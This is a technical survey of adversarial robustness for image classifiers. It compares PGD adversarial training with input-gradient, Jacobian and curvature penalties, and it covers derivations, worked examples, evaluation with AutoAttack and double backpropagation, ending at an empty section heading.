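# Input-gradient, Jacobian and curvature penalties as substitutes for adversarial training

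## Adversarial examples, the robust loss and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Image classifiers are the usual test case, because the alteration can be too small for a person to see. Two families of training methods address this weakness. *Adversarial training* replaces the training images with attacked versions, generated anew at every step, so that the model learns to classify them correctly. A *sensitivity penalty* keeps the images unaltered, or nearly unaltered, and adds a term to the training loss that grows with how fast the model's output or loss changes near each image. The penalty usually takes less computation, but researchers disagree about whether it does the same job.

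*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) reports a typical case of the problem. A Swin Transformer, a modern image classifier, labels 84.19% of test images correctly after ordinary training on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. When an attacker can shift every colour value in each image by up to 4/255, which is 4 units up or down on the 0-to-255 scale of ordinary image files, accuracy falls to 0.00%. It is also 0.00% at 1/255, the smallest change an 8-bit image can record.

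*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why such small changes matter. Suppose a model scores an image by multiplying each of its n colour values by a weight and adding up the results. An attacker who can change each value by up to ε raises the score most by adding ε where the weight is positive and subtracting ε where it is negative. The score then rises by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight, so the effect grows with n even though ε stays fixed. CIFAR-10 images have 32×32 pixels and three colour channels, so n = 3,072. With ε = 8/255 and weights of size 0.01, the score rises by about 0.96. Random noise of the same size would typically move it by only about 0.017, because most of the changes cancel out.

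### The robust loss

Here, a classifier is a function with adjustable weights θ that takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and returns one score per class. The scores are the *logits*, z₁ to z_C, and the predicted class is the one with the highest logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j). The *cross-entropy loss* is ℓ(x) = −log p_y, where y is the correct class. It is near zero when p_y is near one and grows without limit as p_y goes to zero. Ordinary training adjusts θ to reduce the average of ℓ over the training data.

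The *epsilon-ball* around x is the set of inputs within distance ε of x in a given norm. The l-infinity distance is the largest change to any one coordinate, so the "ball" is a box with sides of length 2ε. The l2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance. Strictly, an adversarial example is a valid image inside the ball that the model misclassifies although it classifies x correctly. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, adopted the customary radii of 8/255 in l-infinity and 0.5 in l2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in l-infinity for ImageNet. ε is meant to be small enough that the true label stays the same everywhere in the ball.

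The *robust loss* is the highest loss anywhere in the ball, averaged over the data. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the quantity to minimize:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \ell(x+\delta)\Big]$$

The maximization inside the brackets is the attacker's problem of finding the worst perturbation δ for this image and these weights, and the minimization outside is the trainer's problem. The objective appears unchanged in *Defense That Attacks* (2025), eight years later.

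*Clean accuracy* is the share of test inputs that a model labels correctly with no attack. *Robust accuracy* is the share that it still labels correctly under a stated attack. Ideally, an image would count as robust only if the model labeled every point in its ball correctly. Croce and colleagues note that checking this exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so in practice evaluators run an attack and count the images that the model still labels correctly. A weak attack can miss errors that a stronger one would find, so robust accuracy measured this way is an upper bound on the true value.

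### FGSM and PGD

Goodfellow and colleagues turned their linear argument into an attack, the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM). The attacker runs the image forward through the network to get the loss, then runs the computation backward, as in training, but takes derivatives with respect to the image instead of the weights. Every coordinate then moves by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(x))$$

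If the loss were exactly linear inside the l-infinity box of radius ε, the strongest attack would raise it by ε times the sum of the absolute values of its input derivatives. This sum is the l1 norm of the input gradient, and the l1 norm is dual to l-infinity.

Real losses bend. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) copes with that by taking several smaller steps and recomputing the gradient after each. It starts at a random point in the box, computes the gradient there, and moves every coordinate by a step α in the direction of the gradient's sign. Any coordinate that has left the box goes back to the nearest face. The attack repeats this k times:

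$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(x^{t}))\big)$$

where Π is the step that returns stray points to the box. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with ε = 8, on the 0-to-255 scale, so a coordinate can travel 14 units in a box 16 units wide.

The more curved the loss is, the more PGD gains over FGSM from its extra steps. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at ε = 4/255. Its accuracy was 38.0% under FGSM and 0.2% under twenty-step PGD. After they trained the same network for some further epochs on attacked images, its accuracy was 61.0% under FGSM and 56.9% under PGD. The gap between the two attacks shrank because the loss around each image had become closer to linear.

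I think this claim is compatible with Goodfellow and colleagues' view that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear, although the two seem to conflict.

An attack can succeed in a single step if the loss is straight but steep, and in several steps if the loss is flat at the image and then curves upward. To be robust, a model needs a loss with a small slope at the image and throughout the ball around it.

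### PGD adversarial training

*PGD adversarial training* fits a network to perturbed images, computing new perturbations for each batch against the current weights. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) gives the procedure step by step. For each batch, the trainer starts from a zero or random perturbation δ, takes k signed gradient steps on it, and clips δ to the interval from −ε to ε after each step. The trainer then computes the loss at x + δ and updates the weights to reduce it.

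Adversarial training updates the weights at the attacked point as if δ were fixed, although δ depends on the weights. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem, which implies that, for a continuously differentiable loss, the negative gradient at a true inner maximizer is a descent direction for the robust loss. The theorem's conditions fail for real networks, which are not differentiable everywhere, and PGD finds only approximate maximizers. Mądry and colleagues therefore also give evidence that the procedure works in practice. The loss on attacked images fell steadily during training. When they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around single images, the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers, although they concede that an isolated higher peak could still exist.

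After adversarial training, their wide CIFAR-10 network had 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% accuracy under twenty-step PGD. The same architecture reached 95.2% clean accuracy after ordinary training, so here too robustness came with lower clean accuracy.

The other drawback of adversarial training is the computation it takes. A *pass* is one run through the network, forward or backward. An ordinary training step takes two passes, forward to get the loss and backward to get its gradient in the weights. Each attack step also takes two, forward to get the loss at the current perturbed image and backward to get its gradient in the image. Training with k attack steps therefore takes 2k + 2 passes per batch. Three-step training needs eight, the count Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues give, and the seven-step recipe needs sixteen. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) likewise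 estimates that k-step training takes roughly k + 1 times the computation of ordinary training. The attack steps also have to run one after another, since each starts where the last one ended.

The obvious way to reduce the computation is to set k = 1, but this is unreliable. Wong and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples that started from the clean image. It had 85.18% clean accuracy and 0.00% accuracy under fifty-step PGD. Starting FGSM from a random point in the box, with a step of 10/255, raised the PGD accuracy to 46.06%, compared with 50.69% for seven-step training on a similarly accelerated schedule. With a step of 16/255, it fell back to zero. Wong and colleagues called this collapse *catastrophic overfitting*, in which the network learns to resist only the one-step attack.

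### The derivatives that penalties use

A penalty tries to avoid the loop by asking how the loss behaves near x, without searching the ball. The natural tool is the Taylor expansion, which approximates the loss at a perturbed input from derivatives at the original one:

$$\ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + \delta^{\top}\nabla_x\ell(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta$$

The vector ∇ₓℓ(x) is the *input gradient*, the derivative of the loss with respect to each input coordinate. H is the *input Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues measure *curvature*, which is how fast the input gradient changes as the input moves. The *Jacobian* holds the derivative of every logit with respect to every input coordinate. It does not appear in the formula, which uses only derivatives of the loss. For a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 colour values and ten classes, the input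 gradient has 3,072 entries, the Jacobian has 30,720 and the Hessian has about 9.4 million.

| Object | Shape on CIFAR-10 | Entries | Penalty that uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 3,072 | 3,072 | Input-gradient penalty |
| Jacobian | 10 × 3,072 | 30,720 | Jacobian penalty |
| Input Hessian | 3,072 × 3,072 | 9,437,184 | Curvature penalty |

Computing the input gradient takes one forward and one backward pass. An exact Jacobian penalty takes a backward pass for every class, which is impractical with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, as Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019) point out in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues avoid building the full Hessian by estimating its effect along chosen directions from the difference between two input gradients. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, avoid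 second derivatives. Their local linearity penalty penalizes the gap between the actual loss at a perturbed point and the loss that the input gradient predicts there, but it still needs a short search for the point where the gap is widest.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the input gradient of the cross-entropy loss as a weighted sum of the Jacobian's rows. The row for a wrong class i has weight p_i, the probability the model assigns to that class, and the row for the correct class y has weight p_y − 1. When the model is almost certain of the correct class, all these weights are close to zero, so the input gradient can be close to zero even when the Jacobian is large and the model is easy to fool.

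### AutoAttack

Attacks like PGD follow the input gradient, so a defence that makes the gradient uninformative can defeat the attack without removing the adversarial examples. This is called *gradient masking*, and for some years it made published robustness figures hard to trust. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 and found that seven relied on gradient masking.

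Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 model. The model kept 79.67% accuracy under a strong version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss, but other attacks reduced its accuracy to about 40%. The model's input gradients were zero in nearly every coordinate. Dividing all the logits by a constant, which changes no prediction, made ordinary PGD far more effective.

Their remedy was *AutoAttack*, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the evaluator to tune:

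- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, run on the cross-entropy loss;
- the same algorithm on a loss built from ratios of logit differences, which rescaling the logits cannot affect;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class;
- Square Attack, which uses random search and the model's output scores, and no gradients at all.

An image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks. Croce and Hein ran the attacks on 49 models from recent defence papers and found lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported in all but one case. The drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 models and thirty for 8. The robust accuracy of one model for MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, fell from 64.25% to zero. That of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues fell three points to 44.04%.

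Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test, since an attack designed against a particular defence may do better. RobustBench, which uses AutoAttack as its standard evaluation, was still the most widely used benchmark of its kind in 2026, according to *VanillaBench* (2026). This kind of test matters more for penalties than for most defences, because several penalties are designed to make gradients small.

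Three-step adversarial training uses six of its eight forward and backward passes to search for δ. Can a penalty computed at or near the clean input replace this inner maximization, and how much robustness would be lost?

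## When a gradient penalty equals training on a one-step attack

For a small enough ε, a penalty on the input gradient can replace the search for δ, and the proof takes only a few lines. Keep the first-order term of the Taylor expansion and drop the rest, so that the loss at a perturbed input is ℓ(x) + δ·g, where g is short for the input gradient ∇ₓℓ(x). The clean loss ℓ(x) does not depend on δ, so the attacker only has to make δ·g as large as possible inside the epsilon-ball. Doubling the allowed size of δ doubles the best value of δ·g, so the best value is ε times a constant. That constant is the *dual norm* of g, written ‖g‖₊, the largest value of v·g over all perturbations v of size one. Therefore

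$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\big[\ell(x)+\delta^{\top}g\big]=\ell(x)+\epsilon\,\|g\|_{+}$$

The right-hand side contains no maximization, although minimizing it over the weights means differentiating a derivative.

The attack norm determines the penalty norm. Under an l-infinity limit, the worst perturbation is the FGSM step, which moves every coordinate by the full ε, and the penalty is ε times the l1 norm of g. An l2 limit bounds the length of δ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, δ·g is at most the product of the lengths of δ and g, with equality when δ points along g, so the penalty is ε times the l2 norm of g. Under an l1 limit, the attacker does best by changing only the coordinate with the largest derivative.

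Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, put all these cases into one formula. For an attack limited in the l_p norm, the worst perturbation of the linearized loss is, coordinate by coordinate,

$$\delta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)\left(\frac{|g|}{\|g\|_{q}}\right)^{\frac{1}{p-1}},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

and the penalty is ε‖g‖_q. As p goes to infinity the exponent goes to zero, and the formula becomes FGSM. Lyu and colleagues preferred p = 2. They thought the l1 penalty unnatural because it does not treat all directions of the gradient alike, and they disliked the penalty for l1 attacks because it acts on one coordinate only. They also used the identity in reverse. Instead of adding the penalty to the loss, they moved each training image by δ and minimized the loss there, which roughly doubles training time. Their "gradient regularization"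 is therefore one-step adversarial training under another name.

### The factor of one half

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, state the identity as their Lemma 2: to first order, an attack of size ε in a given norm raises the loss by ε times the dual norm of the input gradient. Their Proposition 3 applies it to the training recipe that Goodfellow and colleagues used, which averages the clean loss and the attacked loss:

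$$\tfrac12\big[\ell(x)+\ell(x+\delta)\big]\approx\tfrac12\big[2\,\ell(x)+\epsilon\|g\|_{+}\big]=\ell(x)+\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\|g\|_{+}$$

Averaging the clean and attacked losses equally gives the penalty a weight of ε/2. Mądry and colleagues' PGD adversarial training uses only the attacked loss, so the matching weight is ε. A comparison between a penalty and adversarial training at "the same ε" depends on which of these two losses the adversarial training uses.

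To first order, training on attacked images gives the same weight update as the penalty, again by Danskin's theorem. This holds even though δ is kept fixed during the update, while the derivative of the penalty takes into account that g changes with the weights. With FGSM, the reason is that δ consists of signs, and a tiny change in the weights flips none of them unless a derivative is exactly zero. To test this, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also trained networks with the derivative passed back through δ. Training took longer, and they found no other significant difference.

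### A worked example

Take a logistic regression model, a linear classifier for two classes labelled +1 and −1. Its loss is log(1 + exp(−m)), where m = y(w·x) is the *margin*, which is positive when the model classifies x correctly. Let w = (2, −1), x = (1, 1) and y = +1. The margin is 1, the clean loss is 0.313 and the input gradient is (−0.538, 0.269). For an attack of size 0.1, the three norms give:

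| Attack norm | Worst perturbation | Dual norm of g | Clean loss plus penalty | True attacked loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | (−0.1, +0.1) | 0.807 (l1) | 0.394 | 0.403 |
| l2 | (−0.089, +0.045) | 0.601 (l2) | 0.373 | 0.378 |
| l1 | (−0.1, 0) | 0.538 (l-infinity) | 0.367 | 0.371 |

The penalty comes close in every row, but not at ε = 0.5, where the l-infinity attack raises the loss to 0.974 and the penalty gives 0.717. The penalty accounts for 90% of the true rise in the loss at ε = 0.1 and 61% at ε = 0.5.

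All of this error comes from the loss function. Because the model is linear, an l-infinity attack lowers the margin by exactly ε‖w‖₁ = 3ε, and FGSM finds the worst perturbation at every ε. The margin falls from 1 to 0.7 in the first case and to −0.5 in the second, where the model misclassifies the point. But the logistic loss is convex and gets steeper as the margin falls, with a slope of 0.269 per unit of margin at m = 1 and 0.622 at m = −0.5. The penalty follows the tangent line at the clean point, which lies below the loss curve everywhere else, so for a linear model with this loss it always underestimates the increase in loss. In a deep network the margin is also nonlinear in the input, and the error can go either way.

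This underestimate can steer training in the wrong direction. Multiplying w by five, to (10, −5), leaves the decision boundary where it was, and the attack of size 0.5 still causes an error. But the margin at x is now 5, and the loss there is almost flat. The clean loss plus penalty falls from 0.717 to 0.057, while the true attacked loss rises from 0.974 to 2.579. Minimizing the penalized loss by scaling w in this way would make the model more confident but no more robust. Adversarial training would discourage this scaling because it minimizes the attacked loss. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues similarly note that rescaling the weights leaves every classification decision unchanged but changes the cross-entropy, and with it how much an attack raises the loss.

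### Where the squared norm comes from

Many published penalties use the squared norm of the gradient, which the hard epsilon-ball does not produce. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, derive it by changing the rules for the attacker. A hard limit fixes one scale, they point out, and can miss an adversarial example that lies just outside the ball. So they let the attacker use a perturbation of any size t and subtract a cost of t²/(2s) from the loss it achieves. The number s sets the strength of the attack. (Finlay and Oberman write δ for it, which here stands for the perturbation.)

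In the linear approximation, a perturbation of size t raises the loss by at most t‖g‖₊, so the attacker maximizes t‖g‖₊ − t²/(2s). The maximum is at t = s‖g‖₊, where the net gain equals the squared penalty, (s/2)‖g‖₊².

They then allow for curvature. Suppose the loss can exceed its linear prediction by at most Ct²/2 at distance t, where C is the largest positive curvature over all inputs. The attacker's net gain is now at most

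$$t\|g\|_{+}-\frac{(1-sC)\,t^{2}}{2s},\qquad\text{with maximum}\quad \frac{s}{2(1-sC)}\,\|g\|_{+}^{2}$$

It follows that the loss under this attack is at most ℓ(x) + (λ/2)‖g‖₊², with λ = s/(1 − sC), which is Proposition 3.1 of Finlay and Oberman, who write δ for s. The paper has two slips here. It gives the curvature term as Ct², but this λ requires Ct²/2, and it gives the weight of the hard-ball penalty as 1/δ when it should be δ.

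The result holds only if s is below 1/C. Beyond that, the attacker's gain from curvature exceeds the penalty on the perturbation, and the bound becomes infinite. Finlay and Oberman say that the trainer need not know s or C, because both are absorbed into λ. But solving for s gives s = λ/(1 + λC), which stays below 1/C however large λ becomes. If the loss is strongly curved, increasing λ therefore hardly increases the attack strength that the bound covers, and only lowering the curvature can increase it substantially.

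The two penalties also weight images differently. The hard-ball attack moves every image by ε, and the plain norm pushes equally hard on images where the loss is steep and images where it is nearly flat. The attack with a quadratic penalty on perturbation size moves an image by s‖g‖₊, which is further where the loss is steeper, and the squared norm pushes harder on those images.

*Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Gong, Dou and Farnia, 2024) derives both cases from one rule. Let h(δ) be any function that penalizes the attacker's perturbation δ. The attacker's largest net gain on the linearized loss is the maximum over δ of δ·g − h(δ), which is the *Fenchel conjugate* of h evaluated at g. If h is zero inside the l-infinity box and infinite outside, the conjugate is ε‖g‖₁. If h is quadratic, the conjugate is a squared norm. If h is zero up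 to ε₁ in each coordinate and quadratic beyond, the conjugate is the elastic net penalty, ε₁‖g‖₁ + ε₂‖g‖₂².

Gong and colleagues wanted cleaner saliency maps, which display input derivatives to show which pixels drive a prediction. They chose the attacker's cost function to produce the penalty they wanted on the map. An l1 penalty tends to push small entries to zero, and *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) attributes the sparse maps of l-infinity adversarial training to an average l1 penalty on the gradient. For a linear classifier, this average is ‖w‖₁, the l1 norm of the weights.

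### Random noise gives a different penalty

Training on randomly perturbed inputs predates adversarial training and also amounts to a penalty, but a much weaker one. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, added to each input a small random vector ξ with uncorrelated coordinates, each with mean zero and variance η². The first-order term ξ·g then averages to zero, and the remaining term is second-order and proportional to η². An attacker chooses the sign of every coordinate of the perturbation, so the first-order terms add up instead of cancelling.

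For a squared-error loss, Bishop's leftover term has two parts. One is the sum of the squared derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs. The other multiplies the output error by second derivatives of the outputs, and it can be negative without limit, which makes the whole expression unsafe to minimize directly. Bishop showed that this troublesome part vanishes, to order η², at the minimum of the total loss. There the output equals the average target for each input, so the errors cancel. The argument needs small noise, plentiful data and a network flexible enough to reach that minimum. The surviving part,

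$$\frac{\eta^{2}}{2}\sum_{k,i}\left(\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial x_i}\right)^{2}$$

averaged over the data, belongs to the family of Tikhonov regularizers, which penalize squared derivatives of the fitted function. For two-class cross-entropy each squared derivative has an additional weight of 1/(y_k(1 − y_k)).

In the logistic example, the noise penalty is 0.49η², so noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each coordinate raises the average loss by about 0.005. The l-infinity attack of size 0.1 raises it by 0.090, about eighteen times as much.

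Bishop's penalty also acts on the derivatives of the outputs, while the adversarial penalty acts on the derivative of the loss. Finlay and Oberman cite Bishop for the claim that training with Gaussian noise is equivalent to squared l2 gradient regularization, which is true only if "gradient" means the derivatives of the outputs. Lyu and colleagues carry the l2 attack to second order and obtain an extra term, (ε²/2)‖g‖₂², which they liken to the effect of Gaussian noise. To get this term, they replace the input Hessian with the product of the gradient with itself, which ignores any curvature in the network.

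### The link to distributionally robust optimization

Statisticians also derived gradient penalties from *distributionally robust optimization*, which looks for a model that does well on every data distribution within a stated distance of the observed one. Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability mass has to move to turn one distribution into the other. At order infinity, no data point may move further than the radius r, and the worst-case loss is exactly the robust loss of adversarial training. At a finite order p, the limit applies to the dataset as a whole, so the attacker can move points further where this raises the loss most. For small r, the penalty is then r·(E‖g‖₊^q)^{1/q}, with 1/p + 1/q = 1, and the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024)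 derives the same term. The factor multiplying r is the average gradient norm at order infinity and the root mean square gradient norm at order two. At order one, Gao and colleagues prove that the worst-case logistic loss of a linear classifier is exactly the clean loss plus r‖w‖₊ at any radius. In the example above, r = 0.1 gives 0.613 instead of 0.403, because this attacker may move a tiny share of the probability mass a very long way.

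Adversarial training itself, at least with two classes, can also be written exactly as training with a penalty. The penalty is a nonlocal measure of the length of the decision boundary, and it depends on the classifier's values throughout the ball rather than on a derivative at the clean input. *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation* (2026) builds on earlier work that recasts adversarial training in this way.

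### How well the match holds in trained networks

Lyu and colleagues discussed the connection between gradient penalties and training on attacked images in 2015 but did not compare the two in experiments. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues did so in 2019 on CIFAR-10, using small networks with six strided convolution layers of 64 channels each and one fully connected layer. They trained each network at one strength ε with one of several methods, which were l1 and l2 penalties on the input gradient, one-step augmentation with l-infinity and l2 attacks, training on seven-step PGD, and a cross-Lipschitz penalty, which shrinks the differences between the gradients of the logits. They then measured accuracy, the average norm of the input gradient, and *adversarial vulnerability*, the share of images whose predicted class an attacker can change.

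As ε varied, the curves for the l1 penalty and l-infinity augmentation almost coincided on all three measures, as did those for the l2 penalty and l2 augmentation. All the gradient penalties and augmentation methods, including PGD, gave the same trade-off between vulnerability and accuracy. The cross-Lipschitz penalty did worse at high strengths. Vulnerability depended almost entirely on the average gradient norm, whichever method had produced it. Repeating the measurements with FGSM, l2 attacks and DeepFool, an attack that looks for a small l2 perturbation that changes the class, changed the level of vulnerability but not the shape of the curves.

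The choice of norm mattered less than the derivation suggests. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues scaled ε by d^{1/p} for an lp attack, where d is the number of input coordinates, so an l2 attack on CIFAR-10 gets a radius about 55 times that of the l-infinity attack. With this scaling, the l1 and l2 penalties gave nearly identical results. The l1 and l2 norms of the gradient were almost perfectly proportional across the networks, so lowering one lowered the other. One would expect this if the gradient's coordinates behave like uncorrelated random numbers of equal variance.

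The attack in these tests was small, with an l-infinity limit of 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3/255, roughly a sixth of the customary 8/255. The experiments on image size, described below, used 0.08%, or 0.2/255, a fifth of one step in an 8-bit image. The match is therefore good evidence about small attacks but weak evidence about the sizes that benchmarks use. At 4/255, PGD already did far more damage than FGSM to the ordinary network that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked, and a first-order approximation of the loss cannot explain that gap.

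On CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 256 pixels per side, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the gradient norm at the clean image was on average only half as large as at nearby points. Even at 0.08%, the penalty's linear prediction would therefore have been about half of the actual rise in loss. Vulnerability still rose with the gradient norm, so the norm ranked the networks well while underestimating the damage. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that this underestimate may be why training on PGD works better in practice than training on FGSM.

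### Image size

Goodfellow and colleagues argued from a linear model that the effect of an attack grows in proportion to d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues correct this to the square root of d. Networks are usually initialized with random weights whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of inputs to a neuron, so a neuron connected to all d inputs has typical weights of about 1/√d. The effect of an l-infinity attack on that neuron is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of its d weights, which is about d/√d = √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that the same growth holds at initialization for deep feedforward ReLU networks, almost regardless of architecture, under assumptions about how the random weights and activations behave.

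Training breaks those assumptions, so they tested the prediction on trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying adjacent pixels, which adds coordinates but no information. They trained one network for each combination of image size and PGD training strength, all with the same number of weights. Across these sizes, the input dimension d grows 64-fold and √d grows 8-fold. After training, the l1 norm of the gradient on test images still grew linearly with √d, and vulnerability grew with it, while clean accuracy did not depend on image size. Stronger PGD training reduced this growth until it disappeared, at about the point where clean accuracy began to fall.

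A second experiment used about 80,000 ImageNet photographs, sorted into 12 broad classes, instead of images with artificially copied pixels. Vulnerability again grew with image size, but PGD training reached better trade-offs between accuracy and vulnerability on the full 256-pixel images than on reduced copies. This suggests that shrinking every image is not the best defence.

### Training images and test images

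A penalty acts only on training images, and the gradients there poorly predict the gradients on other images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tracked the l1 norm of the gradient during training on the enlarged CIFAR-10 images. After about 50 epochs, the norm on training images fell steadily and stopped depending on image size, even without regularization. The norm on test images rose and continued to scale with √d. They suggest that, outside the training images, a network tends to return to the large gradients it had at initialization.

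Part of the reason is that a network that has fitted its training images is almost certain of their labels, which makes the cross-entropy gradient small on those images, as in the logistic example with the enlarged weights. On the test set, the cross-entropy began to rise after about 40 epochs, although the error rate kept falling. The gradient norm and the vulnerability rose and fell with the cross-entropy. Stopping early, when the test cross-entropy was lowest, reduced accuracy slightly and made the networks considerably less vulnerable.

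Adversarial training has this problem too, since it also uses only training images, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues observed the gap between training and new images in networks trained on PGD. A low penalty at the end of training is therefore a poor guide to how steep the loss is on new images, even for attacks small enough that the first-order approximation holds.

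## Computing an input-gradient penalty

Minimizing an input-gradient penalty requires computing how the size of the input gradient changes with the weights. This is a second derivative, taken once with respect to the input and once with respect to the weights. *Double backpropagation* computes it exactly by backpropagating through the backward pass. Finite-difference methods approximate it by comparing the network at two nearby inputs.

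### One step of double backpropagation

Take the squared l2 penalty, so that the objective for one image is ℓ(x) + λ‖g‖₂², where g is the input gradient and λ sets the strength of the penalty. One training step goes as follows:

1. The forward pass runs the image through the network, stores every layer's activations and ends with the loss.
2. The backward pass carries the derivative of the loss down from the logits. Ordinary training can stop at the first layer's weights, but here the pass continues to the image and produces g.
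3. The trainer squares the entries of g, adds them up, multiplies by λ and adds the result to the loss.
4. Backpropagation differentiates this total with respect to the weights.

The last stage takes more work than usual because g depends on the weights in two ways. The backward pass multiplies by each layer's weights, and it also uses the slopes of the activation functions and the softmax probabilities, which come from the forward pass. The derivative therefore has to travel back through the backward pass and then through the forward pass. In symbols,

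$$\nabla_\theta \|g\|_2^2 = 2\,\frac{\partial^2 \ell}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}\,g$$

The mixed second derivative is a matrix with one row per weight and one column per input coordinate. For a CIFAR-10 network with ten million weights it would have about 31 billion entries. Nobody has to build it, because only its product with a vector v matters, and that product is the rate at which the ordinary weight gradient changes as the input moves along v:

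$$\frac{\partial^2 \ell}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}\,v=\frac{d}{d\phi}\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x+\phi v)\Big|_{\phi=0}$$

The vector v is 2g for the squared l2 penalty, sign(g) for the l1 penalty and g/‖g‖₂ for the plain l2 norm. Libraries with automatic differentiation need only a few lines:

```
for each batch of images x with labels y:
    loss    = cross_entropy(network(x), y)          # one value per image
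    g       = grad(sum(loss), x), keeping the graph # backward to the input
    penalty = sum of g * g over each image
    total   = mean(loss + lambda * penalty)
    update the weights using grad(total, weights)   # back through both passes
```

The code differentiates the sum of the losses because differentiating their mean would divide every g by the batch size and weaken the penalty without warning.

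In the logistic model from the previous section, with w = (2, −1) and x = (1, 1), ‖g‖₂² is 0.362 and its derivative in w is (−0.240, −0.673). This derivative is the sum of (0.289, −0.145), which points along w, and (−0.529, −0.529), which points against x. A descent step moves opposite to this derivative, so it shrinks the weights and raises the margin at x. Raising the margin lowers the penalty by making the model more confident, which is how the penalty could fall to almost zero when w grew fivefold.

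*A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (Etmann, 2019) treats the forward and backward passes as one network of twice the depth and backpropagates through it. Etmann counts the multiplications by a layer's weights, which take most of the time. A network with L layers needs 2L − 1 of them for an ordinary training step and 4L − 1 with a penalty on the loss gradient. That is about four passes instead of two, compared with sixteen for seven-step PGD training. The penalty also roughly doubles the storage, because each layer's weight gradient combines one quantity from each of the four passes, so training has to store the results of the backward pass as well as the activations.

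### From character recognition to adversarial examples

The method is much older than adversarial examples. Drucker and Le Cun (1991), in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, introduced double backpropagation to make a network's output change less under small changes in its input, and found that this improved generalization. They had to work out the derivatives by hand. According to Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori (2017), in *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models*, this and slow hardware restricted them to networks with two hidden layers. Varga and colleagues count several independent rediscoveries since then, including their own, and found that the penalty still improves clean accuracy, most of all when training images are scarce. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses the same computation to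 penalize a model's reliance on a shortcut feature in its internal activations.

Ororbia, Kifer and Giles (2016), in *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization*, brought the penalty to adversarial robustness under the name DataGrad. They avoided double backpropagation by replacing the derivative along v with a finite difference. DataGrad computes the weight gradient at x and again at x + φv for a small φ, subtracts, and divides by φ. With a penalty of weight λ, the weights then follow

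$$\Big(1-\frac{\lambda}{\phi}\Big)\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x)+\frac{\lambda}{\phi}\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x+\phi v)$$

For the l1 penalty, v is sign(g), so x + φv is the FGSM example of size φ. As in the previous section, setting λ to φ/2 averages the clean and attacked losses, and setting it to φ uses only the attacked loss. A λ above φ gives the clean gradient a negative weight. DataGrad is therefore one-step adversarial training with an adjustable mix of clean and attacked losses, and each step takes two forward and two backward passes.

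On MNIST, Ororbia and colleagues attacked each network with FGSM examples made from that same network. With perturbations of size 0.1 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, accuracy was 10.83% for an undefended network with three hidden layers, 30.05% for a network with an l1 penalty on its weights, and 83.74% for the l1 version of DataGrad. Clean accuracy also rose slightly, from 97.99% to 98.83%. The gain under attack was measured against the one-step attack that the training imitates, and later MNIST tests usually allow perturbations three times as large.

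### Ross and Doshi-Velez

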